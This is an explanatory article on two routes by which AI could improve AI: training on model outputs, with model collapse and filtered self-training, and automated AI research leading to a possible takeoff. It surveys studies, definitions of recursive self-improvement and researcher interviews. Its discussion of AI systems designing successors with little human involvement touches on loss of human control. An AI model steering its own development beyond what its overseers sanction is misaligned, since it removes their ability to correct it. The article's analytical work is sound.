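# Data recursion and automated AI research as routes to AI takeoff

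## Two ways AI could improve AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help improve AI in two ways. In data recursion, developers train a model on text, code or answers produced by the same model or a predecessor. In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of machine-learning researchers by proposing changes to a model's design, code or training method, running experiments, and keeping what works. Both are loops, since the product of one round goes into the next, and discussions of whether AI could "improve itself" often conflate them. They are of interest because of the possibility of a takeoff, a period in which AI capability grows much faster than before because AI is improving AI.

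### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. A first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including building AI.

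In Good's argument, machines improve AI by designing their successors. He predicts in his abstract that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". The argument does not depend on how much text a machine writes or whether it learns from its own writing, and it does not require a single program that edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development, which could involve a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers.

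Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably". They imply a better machine, but not how much better it would be or how soon the next one would arrive. David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010, the proportionality thesis (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The thesis is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain in intelligence brought a smaller gain in design ability than the last, the machines could keep improving without an explosion.

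### Where each loop acts

A language model is a program that predicts the next fragment of a text. To make one, developers gather data, which is a very large collection of writing and code. They choose an architecture, the layout of the neural network, which includes the number and width of its layers and how information moves between them. They write training code, which runs the network on passages of the data and adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its predictions. Training requires compute, meaning large numbers of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Developers also need evaluation, a set of tests they use to check whether the new model is better than the old one and to decide which of many small trial runs to copy.

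More training usually follows. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes one common form, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and is then trained to make text like its successful attempts more likely. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides the work of developing AI into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

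Data recursion changes only the training data. Suppose model A is trained on human writing, including a few pages about a rare seabird. Its developers have A write ten million articles and train model B on them, using the same architecture, code and chips. Then B writes ten million articles, and the developers train model C on those. None of C's training data was written by humans. If A's articles happened not to mention the seabird, neither B nor C could learn about it.

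Automated AI research can act on any part of the process. Suppose model A runs as an agent, in a loop with tools that let it write and run code over many steps. Its developers give it their training code and ask for a version that trains a model to the same quality in less time. The agent edits the code, runs it, times it, and keeps the edits that help. The developers use the saved time to train a larger model, B, on the same human writing as before. B then finds improvements to the training code that A missed, and the developers use those to train C. In this example, each model helps the next by improving the training code, and none trains on prose that an earlier model wrote.

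In a small example of automated AI research, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent work for two days on improving the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened the training, and the same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent (Fortune, 2026). This did not complete the loop of AI improving itself, because the changes sped up the training of small models and did not make the agent better at finding further changes.

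The two loops can overlap, since a research agent may experiment with training the next model on machine-written text, but the distinction is still workable. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 recent papers by what a system improves. They placed 340 under training on a system's own data, rewards or teaching signals, and 139 under automated research. The sorting was partly automatic and they call it approximate, so the counts are a rough guide to where the activity is. They say that gains in the first group are limited by the quality of the signal the system generates for itself, while improvement in automated research compounds across systems.

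The two examples above also differ in whether anything checked the results. Nobody checked A's ten million articles, but every edit to the training code was timed with a clock. The clock is an evaluator, which is whatever decides that one candidate is better than another. A proof checker, a test set, a human reader or another model can also fill this role. Chen and colleagues include an evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, since "better" has no meaning until something measures it. An evaluator is independent if its verdict does not come from the model being judged or a close relative of it. A clock meets this condition, unlike a model that grades its own essays. Either loop can run with a good evaluator, a bad one or none, so data recursion is not unchecked by definition.

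### Four things a loop can do

Suppose a lab releases one model a year and scores each on a broad measure of capability, and that the score rose by about 10 points a year before AI contributed to the work. Once a loop is running, the scores might fall (100, 97, 90, 78), which is degradation. They might plateau (100, 110, 112, 112), or keep rising by smaller amounts each year (100, 110, 118, 124, 129). Or they might accelerate, rising by a larger amount each year (100, 110, 125, 150, 195). Only acceleration is takeoff, and only if AI's contribution drives it. A lab that tripled its spending on chips could produce the same curve with human researchers alone.

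People often confuse these outcomes. Evidence that research is getting harder is a reason to expect slower improvement, not degradation; the model in the third series ends up 29 points better than it began. A loop that clearly does not degrade may still never accelerate. A one-time speed-up is also easy to mistake for acceleration. If AI tools let a lab work a fifth faster than it would without them, both this year and next, progress becomes slightly faster and then stays at that rate.

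The outcomes can also follow one another. Ord points out that growth which looks explosive at first may turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, which flattens when it meets some limit. If it flattens many orders of magnitude above where it started, the takeoff was still real. In a note on the economics of the subject, two researchers at METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI systems, list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A plateau at some point is therefore close to certain, but the dispute is over what happens before it.

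### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is improvement that also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this sense to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguished a growing capacity to improve from gains on tasks. A chatbot that rereads its answer and corrects a mistake has improved the answer, but the chatbot itself is no better in the next conversation. A coding agent that rewrites part of its own software and keeps the change has made a lasting improvement to itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls a process recursive only if the change also alters the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later changes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also distinguishes lasting improvement of a system from recursive improvement.

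Either loop may or may not be RSI by this definition. Data recursion qualifies if the new model is a better source of training data than its parent, and automated research qualifies if the new model is a better researcher than its parent.

Writers define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. The programmer Simon Willison describes it as AI systems helping to train their successors, a definition loose enough that Willison (2026) could apply it to OpenAI's everyday use of coding agents. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, requires that a model build better versions of itself without human guidance. Anthropic's essay is about as strict. It defines RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." The METR researchers found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI capability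 to AI progress, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and they gave up using it as a technical term. Two people can therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about whether RSI has begun.

A forum thread from February 2026, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, raises a different ambiguity, over what counts as the "self". The opening post distinguishes "easy" RSI, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, from "hard" RSI, in which an AI changes its own architecture and keeps its memories and goals. GPT-5 training GPT-6 would be easy RSI. One commenter objects that RSI is a continuum, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already writes most of the code used to improve it, and it is unclear how far humans must withdraw before the loop "fully" counts.

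In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen would reserve the term for something close to the hard kind. Lermen recalls that Yudkowsky, in 2008, meant a mind rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Current systems have no special insight into their own workings and would improve AI much as human researchers do, by curating data and tuning settings. Lermen thinks self-rewriting with full self-understanding would very likely mean a fast takeoff, whereas automated research has slower feedback, though Lermen still expects it to speed up AI development substantially. Good's argument needs only the easy kind, because a machine that designs a better machine satisfies it whether or not the two are in any sense the same machine.

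For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits in August and September 2025. The participants used "takeoff", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive improvement" in relatively similar ways, and differed more over how they pictured the process. Some of the agreement in usage may come from the method, since the interviewers defined key terms, including "intelligence explosion", when each first came up.

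Participants pictured the process differently. One professor (Participant 13) expected "essentially a humongous search" through training settings, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Participant 6, at a leading AI company, expected something gradual, like an increase in the supply of labor, and objected to the idea that one day somebody will simply get self-improvement to work. Participant 1, also at a leading company, described a threshold that a model crosses when it can judge and rank its own answers, after which the shortage of human time no longer holds back progress. These are three different mechanisms, so evidence against one might not count against the others.

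Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues recruited partly among authors and workshop participants who already worked on self-improvement, and partly by personal referral, so this figure does not measure opinion across the field. Only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Participant 3, again from a leading company, saw no necessary limit on how far self-improvement can go "other than maybe data".

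That remark applies a worry about data recursion to self-improvement in general. Salvaggio similarly compares a closed recursive system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the echoes break into noise. The comparison fits a model that learns from its own unchecked output, which is known to risk model collapse, a loss of rare cases, variety or accuracy over the generations. Salvaggio extends it to agents that carry out research, and some writers go further, concluding that AI cannot improve itself into a takeoff at all. That conclusion depends on whether the limits of data recursion carry over to automated AI research.

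## Training on unchecked outputs and model collapse

Data recursion is unchecked when developers train the next model on whatever the last one wrote, right or wrong, as in the seabird example. Nothing in this loop pushes the model to improve. Even with unlimited data, training rewards only faithful copying, and with limited data, each generation loses some variety. Two short calculations show why.

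### Why copying brings no improvement

Language models learn by minimizing log-loss. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A model that expected what came next has a low loss. Let Q stand for the probabilities with which the old model writes each possible text, and R for the probabilities of its successor. If the successor trains on texts drawn from Q, its expected loss is

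H(Q) + KL(Q||R)

H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how unpredictable the old model's writing is and does not depend on the successor. KL(Q||R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the old model's. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) give this calculation in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* as one step in a wider argument about takeoff, and they call pure self-imitation "an identity operation".

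Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 20 percent. A successor that trains on these answers and keeps the same proportions has an expected loss of 0.72 bits. A successor that was right 90 percent of the time would have a loss of 0.79 bits, because it would assign a lower probability to the wrong answers in its training data. One that was right 70 percent of the time would have a loss of 0.76 bits. Training therefore moves the successor toward 80 percent from either side, even when this makes it less accurate.

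Training never reaches the exact optimum in practice, so successors do differ from their predecessors. But minimizing log-loss on a predecessor's outputs gives no reason to expect the differences to be improvements.

### How variety disappears

Developers can collect only a finite sample of a model's outputs, which misses some of what the model can produce. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the probability that two random outputs differ, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outputs. Suppose developers draw N outputs from a model, and the next model reproduces the frequencies in that sample exactly. Two outputs drawn from the new model have a 1/N chance of tracing back to the same item in the sample, in which case they match. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the old model, which differ as often as before. Expected diversity therefore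 falls to 1 − 1/N of its previous value in each generation.

A model that names one of ten bird species, each with probability 0.1, has a diversity of 1 − 10 × 0.01, or 0.90. If each generation learns from 100 outputs of the previous one, the average diversity after 100 generations is 0.90 × 0.99^100, or about 0.33. A model that names one species 80 percent of the time and a second species 20 percent of the time has roughly the same diversity. Individual runs vary around this average, and some will name only one species by then.

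Rare cases are the most likely to be lost. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, and once its probability falls to zero it never comes back. The same arithmetic describes genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a finite population. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares genetic drift to the irreversible loss of rare words from a corpus.

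The drift does not favor good outcomes. With a fixed sample size, one outcome eventually takes over completely. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that each outcome's chance of taking over equals its original share. A wrong answer that the first model gave 20 percent of the time therefore has a one in five chance of becoming the only answer.

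This kind of loss can also be very slow. With a sample of size N, diversity halves in about 0.69 × N generations, which is 69 generations for a sample of 100 but hundreds of millions for a sample of a billion. In biology, *Population genetics* (2024) calculates that drift alone would need 1.38 million generations to halve the genetic variation of one large population. If models degrade within ten generations, something besides drift must be contributing.

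### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues, whose paper in *Nature* made "model collapse" a widely known term, distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the improbable cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original data, often with much less variety. They attribute errors not only to finite samples but also to networks that may be unable to represent the true distribution and training procedures that may fail to find the best fit even when one exists. These last two kinds of error can also compound from one generation to the next.

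They tested this on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process. They ran each experiment five times.

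They scored the models by perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into each generation, the models got only slightly worse. Even without original data, the later models still predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning, when its perplexity was 115.

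The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the first model continued with a slightly confused account of Perpendicular Revival buildings. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repeated phrases were causing the collapse, so they reran the experiment with a penalty for repetition. Perplexity was twice as high as in the original experiment.

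Part of the speed probably came from generating the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling from everything the model might write. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *FORTIFAI* that methods of this kind over-represent common patterns even if the model is a perfect copy of its data. The next model then learns from a narrower distribution than its predecessor's, which adds to the loss from drift.

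### Keeping the original data

In the harsher of the two experiments, each new dataset replaced the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned this setup in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, since existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They compared replacing the data with accumulating it, where each model trains on the original data plus the outputs of all earlier models.

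They trained small language models, from 9 million to about 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data was therefore also machine-made, but it only needed to stay fixed. Each round started with a fresh model. For the smallest model, the loss on held-out stories began at 1.82. When each round's generated stories replaced the earlier data, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth round and 2.91 by the tenth. When they were added to the earlier data instead, the loss was 1.74 in the fourth round, slightly better than at the start.

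The accumulated dataset was also four times as large by then, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control that replaced the data but let the synthetic set grow at the same rate. The loss still rose, to 2.18, so keeping the original stories helped in a way that more data alone did not. The small improvement from 1.82 to 1.74 is weaker evidence, because models in the accumulation runs took more training steps, which alone could explain it.

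Sampling settings also strongly affected the loss. At a low temperature, which makes a model favor its most probable words, the loss under replacement reached 5.82 by the fourth round and 9.85 by the tenth. With accumulation at the same temperature, the loss was 1.75.

To explain the difference, they analyzed a much simpler learner, linear regression, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy outputs of the model before it. The first model's error depends on the amount of noise, the number of inputs and the sample size. Later errors are multiples of it:

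| Data for each new model | Error of the nth model, as a multiple of the first | At n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs only, fixed amount | n | 100 |
| Latest outputs only, growing amount | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n | about 5.2 |
| Original data and all outputs so far | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² | about 1.6 |

Under replacement, each round adds its noise in full. Under accumulation, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum of these 1/i² fractions never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow.

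A bounded error can still be larger than the error at the start of the loop, by up to 64 percent in this model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise says that accumulation in general can produce a final model worse than one trained only on real data. Accumulation also worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on celebrity faces, the error kept rising slowly even though the original photographs stayed in the training data, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated faces.

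### What counts as collapse

Whether these results show collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some papers define collapse as any rise in error, some require the error to grow without limit, and others look for vanishing variety, lost rare cases or text that the original data could never have contained. Two groups disagreed about the same graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth round and then leveling off. The group that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

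Results within a single paper can also fit different definitions. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous generation's curve, the curve's width shrinks to zero and its distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the center of the curve drifts at random, not because the width shrinks. They also note that in the Wikipedia experiment, as first published in 2023, perplexity leveled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, which is degradation followed by a plateau in the previous section's terms.

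*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone. This is true in the simple sampling model, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected time to total collapse grows with the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original data. They say that with datasets the size of the public internet, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. The calculation leaves out the errors that made the small experiments go wrong so quickly, so it is better evidence against drift as a practical threat than against degradation in general.

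Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that error will not grow catastrophically under realistic conditions. They also expect models to lose some rare cases, but can't say how many. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent. The distinction between the two kinds of harm is still useful, because a model can lose rare cases while its average score stays good.

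### Self-training with larger models

Most of this evidence comes from very small models, while studies that report self-improvement tend to use stronger ones. The collapse may therefore have happened because the models were weak. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI.

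In each of three rounds, the current model wrote one billion tokens and then trained on them. To vary the writing, Nakamura and colleagues started each text with 0, 3 or 64 tokens from the original training corpus. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. The average fell in every round for both models and all three opening lengths. Perplexity on the original corpus was also worse by the third round in every case, although in one setting the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity improved from 9.607 to 9.316 after the first round.

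These losses are small, one or two points over only three rounds, but they show that starting with a capable model is not enough to make the loop improve it.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested filtering for one round. They had the 7-billion-parameter model generate three times as much text as they needed, sorted it by the perplexity the same model assigned to it, and trained on only the low, middle or high third. The averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.5 without a filter and 59.9 at the start. The best filter prevented the loss but brought no gain. Because the same model wrote and scored the text, the filter was not an independent check, and low perplexity only means that the model assigned its own text a high probability.

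Further training can harm a model for reasons unrelated to synthetic data, such as a learning rate that is too high. In control runs, the models trained on a billion tokens of the real data that OLMo-2's developers had used for a later training stage. The 7-billion-parameter model improved to 60.6 and the 13-billion-parameter model stayed at 65.3, so the training settings do not explain the decline.

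Lost variety did not explain it well either, since Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the diversity of the synthetic text and the test scores. The text's quality seemed a more likely cause. When they asked GPT-4o to compare synthetic texts with originals as training material, it chose the originals in 86 percent of cases after the first round of the 7-billion-parameter model's unprompted writing, and in 98 percent after the third. They conclude that self-improvement in other studies probably succeeded because of pipelines that people designed. That is plausible, but they did not run such a pipeline themselves.

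*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) suggests that some reports of very fast collapse result from how random seeds were set during text generation. Liu and Han trained eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own continuations of Wikipedia passages. They generated the text with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, which uses random numbers to choose each word. If a user sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch receives the same random numbers, so the same words tend to be chosen at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training then makes those words more probable, and if the next generation reuses the seed, the same random numbers make them likely to be chosen again.

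When Liu and Han reused the same random seed in each generation, the share of distinct four-word sequences in one model's output fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When they changed the seed each generation, the share ended at 0.95. They also found signs of a shared seed in the data from one peer-reviewed collapse study. But self-training was still harmful when every text had its own seed. Five of the eight models drifted slowly and the other three became incoherent, even though their diversity scores stayed high.

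### How much real data is enough

Accumulation keeps the old human data. Developers can also add new human data in each generation, and the question is whether it still helps once machine-written text vastly outnumbers it. Zenil and colleagues use a simple model of mixing. Let P be the true distribution and α the share of real data in a generation. If there is no sampling error, the next model is

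α × P + (1 − α) × (the current model)

Each generation multiplies the model's distance from P by 1 − α. If α is always 10 percent, for example, 90 percent of the original distance remains after one generation, 81 percent after two, and about 35 percent after ten.

Real data can still correct the error as its share falls toward zero, as long as the share falls slowly enough. For example, if the real share in generation t is 1/(t+2), counting from t = 0, it starts at a half, then falls to a third and then a quarter. The fraction of the original error that remains is 1/2 after one generation, 1/2 × 2/3 after two, and 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 after three. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the fraction remaining after t generations is 1/(t+1). After 99 generations, 1 percent of the original error remains, and the real share is below 1 percent.

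If the share falls as 1/(t+2)² instead, the corrections shrink too quickly and about half of the original error remains forever. To eliminate the error, the sum of the shares over all generations must grow without limit, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does, whereas 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … has a finite sum.

With finite samples, each generation also adds sampling noise. Zenil and colleagues show that the error still vanishes if the number of real examples per generation (the sample size multiplied by the real share) also grows without limit. For example, suppose generation t uses (t+2)² examples with a real share of 1/(t+2), starting from t = 0. Generation 0 then has 2 real examples out of 4, and generation 98 has 100 out of 10,000, so the percentage of human data falls from 50% to 1% even as the amount rises.

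The threshold changes when old data stays in the pool. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies learners that train on everything collected so far, with no way to separate real examples from generated ones. This is closer to how developers scrape the web. If all batches are the same size, the newest one makes up only about 1/t of the pool, so its real examples have less influence. A real share of 1/t then falls too fast, because the corrections shrink like 1/t² and add up to only a finite total. Any fixed share above zero is enough, and so is one that falls more slowly, such as 1/log t. Even if new real data stops arriving, the squared error in the estimated average never exceeds twice its initial value.

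These guarantees concern the very long run. Turgeman and Tirer also found that once more than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error shrinks more slowly than it would with real data alone, and that this slowdown grows without limit as the synthetic share approaches 100 percent. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed proportions of real data are insufficient and that earlier work underestimated the amount required. The disagreement is partly about time, because a small share of human text may be enough for eventual recovery but do little over the next ten models.

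An experiment by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues shows how much the mixing model can differ from practice. Over six stages they lowered the share of real data from 100 percent to a half, a third, a quarter, a fifth and then about 15 percent, almost exactly the sequence that removes the error in theory. Performance still deteriorated, although they could not reliably detect collapse with fewer than six stages. At every stage their current model rewrote all the older material, and the new human text came from a different part of the dataset. In the mixing model every real example helps correct every error, but new articles on other subjects cannot restore a fact that was lost when a model rewrote an old article.

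They delayed the decline by changing the loss so that training skipped words the model already predicted with high confidence. They could then use 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. The earlier calculation assumes ordinary log-loss, and a different objective can change how quickly a loop degrades.

### What the results cover

These results all concern repeated imitation without selection for quality. The successor learns to reproduce its predecessor's outputs, including the mistakes, and any real data in the mix pulls it back toward the original distribution. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering of the outputs to future work, and the perplexity filter in the OLMo-2 study could not separate true sentences from merely familiar ones. The first calculation applies only when the training target is Q, the old model's full output. If a reliable filter had removed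 the 80 percent model's wrong answers before training, a successor that copied the remaining answers perfectly would have been right every time.

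## Training on outputs that have been checked

Real filters make mistakes, and how much a model gains from training on its own filtered answers depends on which mistakes they make.

### The filtering rule

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time. Its developers collect 1,000 answers, 300 right and 700 wrong, and run them through a checker that passes 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. That leaves 340 answers, 270 right and 70 wrong. A successor that copies this set faithfully is right 79 percent of the time.

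The calculation is simpler in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (share of right answers passed) / (share of wrong answers passed)

Here the odds start at 3 to 7. The checker multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, raising them to 27 to 7 (79 percent). A second round raises them to 243 to 7 (97 percent). The model wrote all of this training data itself, so the loop is still data recursion.

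A checker that passes half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones leaves the odds of a correct answer unchanged. One that passes 40 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 2/3, so accuracy falls from 30 percent to 22 percent after one round and 16 percent after two. If the model never answers correctly, its odds stay at zero however good the checker is.

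The rule assumes that the checker makes its mistakes at random. Such mistakes slow the loop down, but consistent ones can stop or reverse it. For example, if a tenth of the wrong answers contain a flaw the checker can never detect, and it rejects all other wrong answers, the first round still brings accuracy to 79 percent. Every remaining wrong answer then has that flaw, so in the second round the checker passes 90 percent of right answers and 100 percent of wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 78 percent.

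In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a similar rule for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In their analysis, learning depends on the share of right answers the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. Accuracy rises toward 100 percent if this difference is positive and falls toward zero if it is negative. They tested this by randomly corrupting the scores while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. The model improved when the difference was positive and got worse when it was negative.

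### From STaR to checkable rewards

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), from 2022, was an early use of filtered self-training for reasoning. A language model works through questions whose answers the developers know, writing out its reasoning. The developers keep the solutions that reach the correct answer, fine-tune the model on them and repeat. When the model fails a question, they show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. This offers a way for the model to learn from questions it has no chance of solving alone, but only if somebody already has the answer.

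A filter that checks only final answers also lets through lucky guesses, as Chen and colleagues note. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained itself on grade-school math for five rounds and took a test of harder problems after each one. The model scored 45.5 percent before this training. Without any check, it ended at 41.4 percent. With a check on final answers, it reached 47.2 percent in the second round and then slipped to 46.2. When the filter also checked the reasoning, which removed about a third of the solutions with correct answers, accuracy rose every round and ended at 51.2 percent.

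AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi without any human games. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses its output to look ahead. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training moves the network toward the search's choices and toward predicting who won. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. The rules of the game determine the winner, so the evaluator is independent of the network. A model that fails every attempt at a math problem has no correct answers to learn from, but AlphaZero avoided this problem because one side often wins even when both play badly.

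Developers now train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to the attempt's advantage.

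Unlike basic STaR, this method also learns from failures, but only when some attempts at the same problem succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn, then contribute nothing to training.

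### Learning from error messages

When a program fails, it often produces an error message that shows what went wrong, which a score of zero does not. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that uses these messages. SDPO was later the target in a test of AI research agents.

The model first answers a question. Then the same model, acting as its own teacher, receives the question again with the error message and a correct solution from another attempt, if there was one. Given this feedback, it assigns probabilities to each token of the original answer and to the alternatives, without writing a new answer. Training moves the predictions the model makes without the feedback toward these informed ones.

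In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was to leave out n. The informed model's predictions differed from the answer at only a few tokens, around where the code set the end of the range. GRPO would have penalized every token in the answer equally.

On 131 competition programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 27.9 percent before training, 41.2 percent after GRPO and 48.8 percent after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. But it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, probably because a weak model makes poor use of feedback.

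Since the teacher is the model itself, it improves during training, and the final model surpassed the original teacher. But most of the gain did not require this recursion. A teacher frozen at the start gave a best accuracy of 48.8 percent, and one that improved but stayed close to its starting point gave 50.6 percent. With no limit on how far the teacher could change, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1 percent.

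SDPO can also make progress before the first success. The original model failed one of the hard problems in all 2,750 attempts, but when Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to that problem alone, the model solved it on attempt 321. This is consistent with the filtering rule, because an error message carries information that a pass or a fail does not.

### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether training of this kind gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) develops the second view as a theory called sharpening. A model that receives no outside feedback cannot create information it does not already have, but it can still improve because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. Developers can have the model write many answers, select the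 one it scores highest, and train it to produce such answers directly, which avoids the computation needed to generate and compare many answers each time.

In the simplest form of the theory, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the complete answer. Picking the most probable of 50 answers often gave better results than picking the most probable token at each step. Sharpening by filtering works only if the original model assigns a reasonable probability to good answers. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement.

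*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) looked for such a limit in training with checkable rewards. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them with many. On one set of math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During another training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

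Lucky guesses do not explain this well. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They conclude that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and sometimes left them unable to find others. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

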